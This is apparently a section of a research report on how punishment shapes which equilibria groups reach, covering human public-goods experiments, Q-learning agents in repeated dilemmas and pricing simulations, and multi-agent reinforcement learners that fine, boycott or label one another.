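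That rise did not make the participants better off. Full cooperation in all three periods could have added at most €1.80 to each person's initial €20. Participants left with €13.41 on average, less than the €20 each would have kept if nobody had contributed or punished.

It is also unclear how much of the rise in cooperation was due to punishment, because all the groups could punish and there were only three periods. Fehl and colleagues attribute the rise to the first round of fines, most of which contributors imposed on non-contributors. If they are right, the vendettas that followed were a costly side effect and did not cause the cooperation.

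When people played in pairs instead of groups, vendettas were rare, at about one for every nine pairs in each period, and around 80% of people cooperated throughout. But the fines also differed. Punishing a partner always cost 50 cents, so people could not begin with a small warning, which may have discouraged them from punishing.

*Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds* (Nikiforakis and Engelmann, 2011) found that people in groups can also avoid feuds. In the experiment, another round of punishment took place only if someone had punished in the previous round and still had money to spend. Only about 7% of groups had enough rounds of punishment for a vendetta to be possible. Fehl and colleagues calculate that groups averaged about 0.03 vendettas, compared with 0.99 in their own experiment.

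Nikiforakis and Engelmann's participants recognised the danger of revenge and often chose not to punish. They had good reason to be careful, because an opponent could spend all their remaining money on a single act of revenge. They could also end the exchange by not punishing back, whereas in Fehl and colleagues' experiment the next punishment round came whatever people did. But if nobody dares to punish, free riders have little reason to contribute.

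### Where and when punishment pays

The effect of punishment also varies between societies. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter compared how students in 16 cities played the same public goods game with and without punishment. In some cities, people mostly fined those who had contributed less than they had. In others, it was also common to fine people who had contributed as much or more, which is called antisocial punishment, and the option to punish raised cooperation much less.

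Herrmann and his co-authors found more antisocial punishment in societies where surveys showed weaker norms of civic cooperation and less trust in the rule of law. This correlation between societies does not show that weak civic norms cause antisocial punishment. Participants didn't learn who had punished them, so anyone who wanted revenge had to guess who was responsible, for example by assuming it was the highest contributors.

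The details of the game can matter as much as the society. Fatas and Mateu (2015) showed this in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, using students in Valencia, Spain. They chose southern Europe because earlier studies had found a lot of antisocial punishment there. Groups of four played 20 rounds without punishment and then 20 with it. Each person received 50 units a round and chose how many to put into a group account.

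In the ordinary public goods game, each unit in the account paid 0.5 to every group member. In the weakest-link game, the account paid every member twice the lowest contribution in the group.

The weakest-link game is a direct test of equilibrium selection, because every equal level of contribution is an equilibrium even in a single round. Suppose everyone contributes 30. A member who gives one unit more loses it, because the lowest contribution is still 30. A member who gives one unit less saves 1 but loses 2 from the account. The same reasoning applies at every level, from zero contributions, where each member gets 50, to full contributions, where each gets 100. With the steps that Fatas and Mateu allowed, the game has 501 such equilibria, and all except full contribution are bad in the technical sense.

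| | Ordinary game | Weakest-link game |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the public good without punishment, as a share of the maximum | 41% | 53% |
| Size of the public good with punishment | 60% | 83% |
| Share of the possible gain in earnings achieved without punishment | 41% | 46% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved with punishment | 18% | 69% |

Punishment increased the public good in both games, but it raised earnings only in the weakest-link game, where 11 of the 14 groups earned more with it. In the ordinary game, 11 of the 15 groups earned less with it, because the fines cost more than the extra contributions were worth.

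Most of the difference came from antisocial punishment, in which people fine members who contributed more than they did. This happened in 33% of cases in the ordinary game and 8% in the weakest-link game. People punished low contributors about equally often in both. High contributors in the ordinary game also tended to reduce their contributions in the next round, whereas those in the weakest-link game kept theirs high and waited for the others to catch up.

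One possible reason is that low contributors in the weakest-link game don't profit from the others' generosity, so their interests are much closer to the group's. They may be contributing little only because they expect someone else to do the same, and they learn from a fine that others are aiming higher. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, as every group had played 20 rounds before the fines became available. But the groups in the ordinary game had the same practice, and their earnings fell.

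Whether punishment is worth its cost can also depend on how long a group plays. In a 2008 paper, Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared groups that played a public goods game for 10 rounds with groups that played for 50. Over the longer period, the gains from cooperation outweighed the cost of the fines. Groups usually have to punish most while they are establishing cooperation, and once members expect a fine for free riding, the threat alone can deter much of it. Ten rounds may be too few to recover the cost of the early fines.

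*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) points out that such evidence depends on a long horizon and on punishment that nobody can avenge. Where people can take revenge, more rounds also give them more chances to do so. A fund like Abbink and colleagues' loses 0.2 on every unit, so cooperation produces no gains to pay for the fines, however long the group plays.

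## Which equilibria do reinforcement learners reach in repeated games?

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It may start with only a table of numbers, whereas people bring habits and ideas of fairness to these games. Researchers have paired such programs in repeated dilemmas and simulated markets, mostly using a method called Q-learning. The programs often end up cooperating, but deterrence against defecting is not always the reason.

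### How Q-learning works

A Q-learner keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the discounted total it will earn if it takes action a in situation s and chooses well afterwards. After each round, it corrects the estimate for the action it took:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + δ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the payoff the learner just received, s′ is the new situation and max Q(s′, a′) is its highest estimate there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, scales the correction. Suppose an estimate is 10, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.8. If the learner receives 1 and its highest estimate for the new situation is 9, the action now looks worth 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2, so the estimate falls to 9.82.

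The learner normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Under ε-greedy exploration, it occasionally takes another action, at a rate set by ε, to keep learning about the alternatives.

Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, Q-learning eventually finds the best reply. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, point out that this guarantee disappears when both players are learning. Each player's estimates reflect how the other used to behave, and acting on them can change how the other behaves. For example, a learner may discover that defecting against a cooperator yields a payoff of 3 and start defecting just as the other player does the same.

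### What a one-round memory can sustain

In many studies of the prisoner's dilemma, the learner chooses its action based on what both players did in the previous round. There are four possible situations and two actions to choose from in each, so there are 16 strategies. Meylahn and Janssen (2021), in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, find the equilibria by linking strategies to their best replies. In the prisoner's dilemma, only three strategies can be best replies to themselves. The table also includes lose-shift, which learners can pass through on the way to cooperation.

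| After the last round | Always defect | One-round grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift | Lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| Only one cooperated | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Both defected | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Can it be an equilibrium? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Win-stay lose-shift cannot deter defection in the running dilemma, where help is worth 2 to the recipient. If help is worth 3 instead, the strategy can deter defection when δ is above 1/2. The payoffs in this richer dilemma are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Grim trigger is an equilibrium there if δ is above 1/3.

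### From defection to cooperation

In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) prove that Q-learners can move from always defecting to win-stay lose-shift. Both players in their model use the same table of estimates (self-play). The proof requires that win-stay lose-shift be an equilibrium and that the starting estimates be optimistic, within limits.

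In the richer dilemma at δ = 0.8, permanent defection is worth 5 and permanent cooperation is worth 15. Suppose two learners start just after a mutual defection with these estimates:

| After the last round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 7 | 9 |
| Both cooperated | 12 | 13 |

They also start out preferring to defect if only one of them cooperated. With α = 0.1 and no exploration, they learn in three stages:

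1. Both defect for 35 rounds. Their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls from 9 towards its true value of 5. Once it is below 7, they cooperate instead.
2. They are now playing lose-shift, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 13 towards 9.4, the value of continuing to alternate.
3. After four rounds of this, that estimate is below 12. From round 40 on, both always cooperate, and their estimate for doing so rises towards 15.

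The result depends on the starting estimates. If the starting estimate of 7 were 4, the learners would defect forever, because their estimate for defecting never falls below 5. If the starting estimate of 12 were 9, they would keep alternating and average 2 per round instead of 3.

These learners never encounter a round in which only one of them cooperates, so their plan to defect after such a round still comes from their starting estimates. Yet the threat of that defection makes their cooperation an equilibrium.

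Bertrand and colleagues prove that learners that explore reach win-stay lose-shift or lose-shift with high probability if the learning and exploration rates are low enough. In their simulations, no pair cooperated when the exploration rate was 0.2, because with so many random actions win-stay lose-shift was no longer an equilibrium. They also trained a small neural network against a random opponent, which taught it to defect. When they then trained it against itself, it also moved to win-stay lose-shift.

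The proof requires self-play, but two learners with separate tables can also cooperate. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations from Barfuss and Meylahn's *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2022) in which separate learners switched between strategies but mostly played win-stay lose-shift.

### How likely is each equilibrium?

A proof that learners can reach cooperation from suitable starting estimates doesn't show how often they will. Meylahn (2025), in *Quantifying the likelihood of learning collusive strategy equilibria*, studies that frequency for a version of Q-learning that provably converges in three games with one-round memory. Meylahn identifies each equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it.

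For the richer dilemma at δ = 0.8, we can similarly start from each of the 16 strategies and find the best reply to it, then the best reply to that, and so on. This leads to always defect from 13 strategies, to win-stay lose-shift from two and to grim trigger from one. Tit for tat is among the 13, because the best reply to it is to always cooperate, and the best reply to that is to always defect. Two learners who start with random strategies and take turns switching to the best reply therefore end in permanent defection 81% of the time. Raising the value of help from 3 to 5 doesn't change these numbers.

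The value of help matters much more if the learners never stop exploring. A pair then keeps moving between equilibria. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) measure the share of time the pair spends in each. The pair leaves an equilibrium when random fluctuations reverse the order of a learner's value estimates for two actions in some situation. This is most likely where the two estimates are closest, so Meylahn and Schäfer predict that the pair will spend most of its time in the equilibrium where the smallest gap between estimates is larger.

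In the richer dilemma at δ = 0.8 with almost no exploration, a player who expects the other to always defect loses 1 by cooperating. Under win-stay lose-shift, a player who defects after mutual cooperation gains 1 now but loses 1.6 later, a net loss of 0.6. Defection is therefore more stable, even though mutual cooperation gives three times the payoff. As with risk dominance, stability depends on how much a player loses by deviating alone from each equilibrium.

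| Requirement at δ = 0.8 | Value of help, if it costs 1 |
|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium (almost no exploration) | More than 2.25 |
| It is more stable than always defect (almost no exploration) | More than 3.5 |
| It is more stable than always defect (random actions in 10% of rounds) | More than about 4.2 |

Meylahn and Schäfer tested their rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. The rule scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure of accuracy, while always predicting the same outcome would score at most 0.5. Grim trigger hardly ever appeared, even though it's an equilibrium for many of these payoffs, because learners that keep exploring don't stay there.

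Other learning methods can also have several stable outcomes. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (2026) finds three in the prisoner's dilemma for agents that learn action values and a strategy at the same time.

### Missing an outcome that suits everyone

Learners can settle on a bad equilibrium even when their interests don't conflict. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (Komatsu, 2026) uses a game in which two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 0 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets 1. In a single round, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

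Yet lose-shift, which is never an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, is one here if δ is above 1/2. Two players who use it alternate between payoffs of 3 and 0, for an average of 1.5. If one of them always cooperates instead, the other never sees a mutual defection, so it never cooperates again and the cooperator gets only 1 per round. Like the prisoners at 99 degrees, each player keeps to a harmful pattern because the other would punish an attempt to improve it.

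Komatsu ran 1,000 pairs of independent Q-learners for 10 million rounds under each of six conditions. The table shows how many pairs learned each strategy, leaving out pairs whose members learned different ones.

| Initial exploration rate | Strategy favoured by starting estimates | Always cooperate | Win-stay lose-shift | Lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None, win-stay lose-shift or lose-shift | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
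| 2% | None | 823 | 64 | 13 |
| 2% | Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 999 | 0 |
| 2% | Lose-shift | 0 | 7 | 993 |

Two players who use win-stay lose-shift also cooperate in every round, so only the last column shows pairs stuck in the bad equilibrium. Pairs rarely got stuck there unless their starting estimates favoured it, but a small bias could be enough. Komatsu gave the favoured actions a starting value of 1 and the others 0, while the estimates for lose-shift eventually rise to about 30.

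Heavy exploration solves the problem in this game because it keeps learners from detecting each other's threats. If the other player acts at random, a learner's actions don't affect how that player responds, so the learner finds the best action for a single round. The best action is to cooperate in the harmony game but to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and Bertrand and colleagues' neural network learned to defect when trained against a random opponent. More exploration early on therefore doesn't generally favour the better equilibrium.

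### Cooperation without enforcement

Some Q-learners have no memory of the previous round. They keep one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting, so they cannot follow a rule such as "defect if the other player just defected". Banchio and Mantegazza show that two such learners can still cooperate much of the time, through what they call spontaneous coupling.

Suppose two memoryless learners play the running dilemma with α = 0.1 and care only about the current round. They have been cooperating, and in round 1 player 1 tries defecting.

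| Round | Player 1's estimates (cooperate, defect) | Player 2's estimates (cooperate, defect) | Player 1's action | Player 2's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00, 1.95 | 2.00, 1.90 | Defect (exploring) | Cooperate |
| 2 | 2.00, 2.06 | 1.80, 1.90 | Defect | Defect |
| 3 | 2.00, 1.95 | 1.80, 1.81 | Cooperate | Defect |
| 4 | 1.80, 1.95 | 1.80, 1.93 | Defect | Defect |
| 5 | 1.80, 1.85 | 1.80, 1.84 | Defect | Defect |
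| 6 | 1.80, 1.77 | 1.80, 1.75 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

While both learners defect, their estimates of the value of defecting fall. Their estimates for cooperating don't change and still largely reflect the time when the other player was cooperating. Both therefore return to cooperation at about the same time, without either intending to punish or reward the other.

The cycle depends on this outdated information. If the learners could also see what cooperating would have earned them in each round, their estimates for cooperating would fall during mutual defection too. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners avoid these cycles and stop using dominated strategies if they update their estimates for all actions at the same speed. In this game, that means they defect. An online auction's organiser could therefore prevent this kind of collusion by giving the bidding algorithms more feedback.

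Cooperation is harder to reach if the learners start out defecting. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, shows that they can get trapped in defection because trying cooperation raises their payoffs only if both do it at once. If each tries it in 5% of rounds, they do so together about once in 400 rounds. Each lone attempt earns 0, which lowers that learner's estimate of cooperation's value. Compte then lets each player add a fixed bias towards one action when choosing. A player can benefit from a bias towards cooperation, because it makes long spells of defection rarer and shorter.

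Dolgopolov (2024) shows in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* that if exploration gradually stops, the behavior of memoryless learners depends on their learning rate and the payoffs. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) uses stochastic stability to study the same kind of learner. Its subtitle, "Sure to Fail, Slow to Fall", distinguishes the long-run outcome from the time it takes to get there, as the example of the hundred hunters does.

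### Testing for punishment

To test whether a threat sustains cooperation, researchers can stop the learning, force one player to defect once, and then let both follow their learned strategies. The table shows what would happen in the richer dilemma at δ = 0.8, starting from mutual cooperation.

| What both players have learned | What follows player 1's forced defection | Effect on player 1's total |
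|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | One round of mutual defection, then cooperation | −0.6 |
| One-round grim trigger | Permanent mutual defection | −7 |
| To cooperate, with no memory | Immediate return to cooperation | +1 |

Only in the first two cases would a player lose by defecting. The memoryless learners cooperate because each has misjudged the value of defecting.

Learning should be stopped before this test is run. In the six-round example, player 1's defection led to four rounds without mutual cooperation, and player 1 earned 6 over the first five rounds instead of 10. That looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, although neither learner could remember the defection.

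Even a pair of learners that passes the test may not have learned from experience that the threat works. Bertrand and colleagues' learners without exploration would pass, although their readiness to punish comes from their starting estimates. Meylahn and Schäfer cite Abada and Lambin, who argue that apparent punishments in pricing simulations may likewise be a by-product of how the algorithms learn, and that the cooperation results from exploration that dies out over time. To address this objection, researchers would have to check whether the strategies are best replies to each other and survive continued exploration.

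### Algorithms that set prices

In a 2020 paper, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello let Q-learning firms set prices in a simulated market and remember the prices from the previous round. The firms' profits usually exceeded the competitive level by 70% to 90% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits.

Calvano and his co-authors then forced one firm to cut its price for a round. The other firm cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to high prices over the next several rounds. The temporary price war usually made the original cut unprofitable. This is evidence of enforcement, because a firm without memory could not have responded to the cut.

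*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) repeated the simulation with different discount factors. The average collusion index, which measures how far profits exceed the competitive level, rose from 0.20 at δ = 0.1 to 0.65 at δ = 0.95. Patience should raise the index if the threat of later punishment sustains high prices. But firms with δ = 0.1 give little weight to losses from a future price war, so part of the 0.20 may have another cause.

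The same study also looks at the strategies themselves. Each firm can choose from 15 prices, so there are 225 pairs of prices, and the learned strategies determine which pair follows each one. Researchers can draw these transitions as a graph to see where every price cut would lead, instead of testing one at a time.

Average profits can hide differences between runs. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, points out that Q-learning sellers can end up with different stable prices or with prices that cycle. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) identifies three kinds of strategy, including grim trigger, that can keep prices above the competitive level. Possnig (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and collusion*, derives the conditions under which learners that choose how much to produce will not learn the competitive equilibrium. None of these results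 guarantees that learners reach the most profitable equilibrium, whereas Wang and Wu's specially designed exploration rule can guarantee it.

The strongest practical objection is that learning to collude may be too slow to matter in practice. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) saw "no immediate reason for alarm". The later journal version concludes that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. The simulations often run for hundreds of thousands of rounds or more. A million price changes would take almost two years at one per minute and over 2,700 years at one per day. The competitors in these simulations also all commit to the same algorithm, which real firms may not do.

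Firms could avoid some of the delay by training their algorithms before using them. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang therefore study a game in which each firm chooses among pretrained algorithms, some competitive and others collusive. A firm may prefer an algorithm that exploits a cooperative rival.

Collusion can also arise in asset markets. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates traders who have private information about an asset. Their algorithms learn to earn more than they would under competition, without communicating. They do this through two mechanisms, one of which is a price-trigger strategy, where certain price movements set off a punishment.

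This cooperation harms customers. Suppose the two firms in the earlier example, which choose how much to produce, achieve 65% of the possible gain in profit. Together they earn 2.6 more than under competition, while customers lose about 6.2.

Some evidence also comes from a real market. Bertrand and colleagues describe a study by Assad and co-authors (2024) of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms spread after 2017. Adopting them raised profit margins only when several competitors did so. This is consistent with collusion, but we can't tell from higher margins alone whether the algorithms deterred price cuts through the threat of retaliation or kept prices high without it.

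## What happens when reinforcement learners can sanction one another?

A learner that can only set a price, or choose between cooperating and defecting, has to punish others with the same actions it uses to earn rewards. Researchers have also built simulated worlds in which learners can fine, freeze, boycott or label one another. Most of this work uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates, so an agent can learn from an image of its surroundings. Sanctions often raise cooperation, but usually because the designer supplied the rule or rewarded the agents for enforcing it. Most of these systems could have enforced a worse rule, and some did.

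### Labels that learners ignore

A bad reputation is a sanction if others refuse to help agents who have one. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) tested whether Q-learners would learn to sanction one another this way. Ten agents met in random pairs, with 200 encounters in each of 10,000 episodes. Helping lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by more. A central observer labelled each agent good or bad by stern judging, a rule under which agents earn a good label by helping good partners and refusing to help bad ones.

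Evolutionary models predict about 70% cooperation in a group of this size when the benefit is 5. The Q-learners cooperated hardly more than they did under a rule that labelled everyone bad. Even with a benefit of 10, they reached only about 40% cooperation.

Defection is still an equilibrium under stern judging. If everyone defects, an agent becomes good after meeting a bad partner and bad after meeting a good one. About half the agents are then labeled good and half bad, and the labels don't predict who will help.

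Anastassacos and colleagues then seeded the population with agents fixed to help only good partners. Once these agents made up 20% of the population, the others reliably learned to do the same. This threshold follows from the payoffs. Helping a good partner lowers an agent's payoff by 1 now but secures a good label for the next encounter. That label is worth 5 if the next partner is a seeded agent and nothing if the next partner always defects, so helping raises the agent's expected total payoff when the seeded share is above 1/5.

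A threshold this low would favour cooperation in the models of rare mistakes, but the unseeded learners still defected. Anastassacos and colleagues attribute this partly to early training, when the agents behave too erratically for any of them to learn the value of a label.

Their other remedy was to base part of each agent's reward on what its strategy would earn against itself. An agent that always helps would earn 4 against itself, and one that always defects would earn 0. If this part has a weight above 20%, always helping is better than always defecting even when no agents pay attention to labels. The added reward therefore changes the game as well as the choice between its equilibria.

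Stern judging raised cooperation to at most 75%, because some agents learned to help only partners labelled *bad*. This reversed rule works just as well if everyone follows it, because stern judging gives a bad label to anyone who helps the bad or refuses the good, so everyone is labelled bad and everyone helps. But agents who read the labels in opposite ways refuse each other. Adding 5% seeded agents led the population to read the labels the same way and raised cooperation to at least 90%.

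The problem was much harder when the agents also had to learn how to assign the labels. With half the population seeded, the rest cooperated only about 30% of the time. Combining seeding with the added reward raised this to 80%.

Whether seeding promotes a good rule depends on how the seeded agents behave. Seeded agents that helped only agents labelled bad would teach the reversed rule, and seeded defectors would reduce the benefit of having a good label.

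*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and relies less on fixed rules. Its ten agents learn how to judge others and how to act on those judgements, using only the rewards from the game. Each agent gives every other agent a score between −1 and 1, starting at 0, and updates the scores using its neighbours' opinions and its own last two encounters with each partner. Song and colleagues report that cooperation and a shared way of judging emerge together, without seeded agents.

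Part of the training penalises agents for departing from their neighbours' average opinion. This helps them agree on what a score means, but it would also help a bad standard spread. Song and colleagues count a norm as established when the agents make similar judgements, whether or not the norm is good for them.

*Emergence of cooperation* (2026) finds that reputation can also promote cooperation without directly rewarding cooperative acts, by changing how agents use social information when they learn from each other.

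### Practising on pointless rules

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied punishment in a world with 24 kinds of berry. Eight agents at a time collect berries worth 4 each. One kind is poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent starts to get only 1 from each berry, and the delay makes it hard to learn which kind caused the drop.

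Agents can fire a beam that reduces the target's reward by 35 and the shooter's by 20. In some versions of the world, eating a forbidden berry leaves a mark that other agents can see. Anyone who hits a marked agent receives 35, for a net gain of 15.

Köster and colleagues compared three conditions: no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With the poison taboo alone, they first became better at hitting marked agents and then began to avoid the poisonous berry. Adding the taboo on the harmless berry gave agents more practice at hitting marked agents, and they ended up eating less poison than agents with only the poison taboo. Some groups with only the poison taboo later relapsed into hitting unmarked agents, but no group with both taboos did.

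Enforcement reduced the group's total reward by 20 for each correct hit, the value of five healthy berries, and by 55 for each mistaken one. The pointless taboo therefore raised total reward only in the middle of training. A later version of the study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, reports that the extra taboo improved overall returns.

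These agents would probably have learned to enforce a harmful rule too. The environment fixed which berries were forbidden and gave the same reward for punishing either offence, so enforcing a taboo on a nutritious berry would have been just as rewarding. The reward also removes second-order free riding, because agents gain 15 from punishing and need no outside pressure to do it.

### Learning the rule from the sanctions

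*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that have to work out the rule themselves. Sixteen agents share 384 sites where red, green or blue berries grow, and they can replant a site in another colour. Berries of a given colour grow faster when more sites have that colour. Half the agents get a reward of 2 from a red berry and 1 from a green or blue one, while the other half get 2 from green and 1 from red or blue.

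The table compares possible outcomes, assuming that everyone eats whatever grows and ignoring the time spent planting.

| Planting | Growth relative to an even split | Average reward per berry | Growth × reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split of three colours | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All blue | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All red or all green | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Any shared colour is better than an even split, but each agent would rather eat than plant. Agents can zap one another, which freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards subtracts 10 from the target's reward and removes it from the world for a while.

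Each agent also has a classifier, a neural network that uses the public record of zaps to predict which behaviour the group will punish. The agent gets a bonus of 0.2 for zapping someone when its classifier predicts punishment, and loses 0.4 for zapping someone when it doesn't.

Over 20 runs, these agents usually planted one main colour and earned more than ordinary learners. They zapped about as often, so the improvement came from choosing different targets. But some groups settled on blue. If the agents happened to plant blue early and punish those who didn't plant, their classifiers learned this pattern and the bonus reinforced it.

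The norm sustains blue, although no agent prefers it to red. Switching to red would double the reward per berry for half the agents and leave it unchanged for the other half, so blue does not quite meet this report's definition of a bad equilibrium.

Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifiers after a set time. When they let training continue in a second world, where agents clean up pollution, rewards rose early and then fell, possibly because the classifiers lose the ability to recognise an offence once it becomes rare. Stopping training prevents this, but it also preserves a poor definition of an offence if the group has learned one.

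In a later test, *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) put two agents of this type in the Coin Game, where each agent gets 1 for any coin it takes but loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. The outcome was much worse, as both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. The bonus alone can sustain this, because the more the agents punish, the more punishment their classifiers predict, and the more often punishing earns a bonus.

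### Enforcing a rule that lowers payoffs

An obedient majority can enforce a rule without fines by boycotting those who break it. In Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, ten agents collect apples under a rule against taking more than three at a time, and eight of them always obey. Sun and colleagues reduced the boycotting agents' rewards in proportion to what known rule-breakers collected, which gave the boycotting agents a reason to keep apples away from them.

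The table shows how many apples the other two agents collected.

| | Both obey | One obeys, one breaks the rule | Both break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boycott | 728 each | 677 and 935 | 844 each |
| Boycott | 728 each | 683 and 481 | 678 each |

Without the boycott, both agents break the rule and get 844. With it, obeying is the better choice whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium gives them 728 each. (If the other agent breaks the rule, the advantage of obeying is only about 5 apples, which may be within the noise of the simulation.)

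Sun and colleagues' results don't show that the rule protects the apple trees in the long term, which is how they defend it. In a similar experiment with five agents, the group collected about 4,924 apples when everyone obeyed and 4,967 when one agent broke the rule and wasn't boycotted. The boycott enforced a rule that reduced the harvest, at least over the 1,000 steps of each episode. A boycott would work the same way for any rule whose violations the agents could detect, provided that most of them already obeyed it.

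### When fair-minded agents disagree

The agents in these studies learned alongside the agents they interacted with. When companies train agents separately, each may learn to enforce something different. Stastny and colleagues studied this with the game described earlier, in which two players get 4 and 1 if both choose one option, 2 each if both choose another, and nothing if they choose differently.

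They define ideas of fairness as welfare functions, which score an outcome by combining the players' payoffs. The table shows how three such functions score the two options and a coin toss between them.

| Outcome | Average payoffs | Sum | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal option | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Equal option | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared coin toss | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

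Each function ranks a different outcome highest, although all three are impartial between the players. In a symmetric version, where the options give the players 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, a fair coin toss between the options is optimal under all three.

Stastny and colleagues adapted a learning version of tit for tat to work with any welfare function:

1. The agent learns a pair of cooperative strategies, one for each player, that together maximise the welfare function.
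2. It also learns a punishment strategy that minimises the other player's reward.
3. During play, it compares the other player's actions with the cooperative strategy and calculates what the other gained by departing from it.
4. If it detects a violation, it punishes for a limited time and then returns to cooperation.

In the game with the equal and unequal options, agents with conflicting welfare functions could keep getting nothing. They didn't treat each other as violators, because nobody gains from a mismatch, but they had no way to change their choice.

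The mistaken punishments described earlier occurred in a more complex version of the Coin Game. The two players earn the largest total by always collecting special coins together, but this benefits one player more than the other. An agent that values equality as well as the total would sometimes let the disadvantaged player take a different coin alone, and an agent that maximises the total may punish this.

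The table shows how well pairs of agents did, where 1 is the best possible score under at least one of their welfare functions. The rows and columns stand for the two player positions.

| | Other maximises the total | Other also values equality | Other accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Also values equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

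Clashing agents scored 0.12 with the roles one way and 0.92 with them swapped, probably because a clash matters only when the disadvantaged player claims the extra coins. If that player maximises the total and never claims them, the other player has nothing to punish.

The last row and column show results for the norm-adaptive agents mentioned earlier, which check whether the other agent is following a different norm before punishing it. If it is, they choose again from their own list of acceptable welfare functions. Making either agent in the worst pair adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to at least 0.69.

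Since a flexible agent gives way to a stubborn one, designers may not want theirs to be flexible. Suppose two companies each decide whether their agent will insist on its preferred option or accept either, and that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on each option. After the first few rounds, the average payoffs are as follows.

| | Player 2 insists on 2, 2 | Player 2 accepts either |
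|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists on 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 accepts either | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both agents are flexible, each company would gain by making its own agent stubborn. In the equilibria where the companies don't randomise, one agent is stubborn and the other is flexible. The companies disagree about which agent should give way, so flexibility has only moved the selection problem from the agents to the companies that design them.

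Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is hard to avoid. If both plans are equilibria and each player insists on its favourite, player 1 can get at most 2 and player 2 at most 1. For example, if player 1 got more than 2, it would have a reason to abandon the equal plan, which would then not be an equilibrium.

Requiring an impartial welfare function excludes some bad rules. If one equilibrium gives the two players 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, no impartial function that also requires efficiency would select the second. Punishment alone does not exclude such rules, because the agent would use it to enforce whatever function its designer chose.

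### Punishment in proportion to harm

Tang and colleagues designed their 2026 method to avoid two weaknesses of earlier work. Ordinary learners often fail to punish because punishing reduces their own reward, while learners that get a bonus for punishing may pursue the bonus instead of the game's rewards.

In the new method, each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt its own reward most. It then fines those actions, with larger fines for more harmful ones. If fines don't reduce an opponent's defections, the agent punishes that opponent less often.

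Tang and colleagues tested the method in four simulated worlds, setting the maximum fine equal to the punisher's cost. The fines were 1.1 in the Coin Game, 2.1 in a snow-clearing game, 0.4 in a stag hunt and 0.7 in a foraging game where some agents can eat berries that permanently damage the others' food. The table shows the group's total reward, excluding the fines and the cost of imposing them.

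| | Coin Game | Snow clearing | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained harm predictor | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 60.6 |
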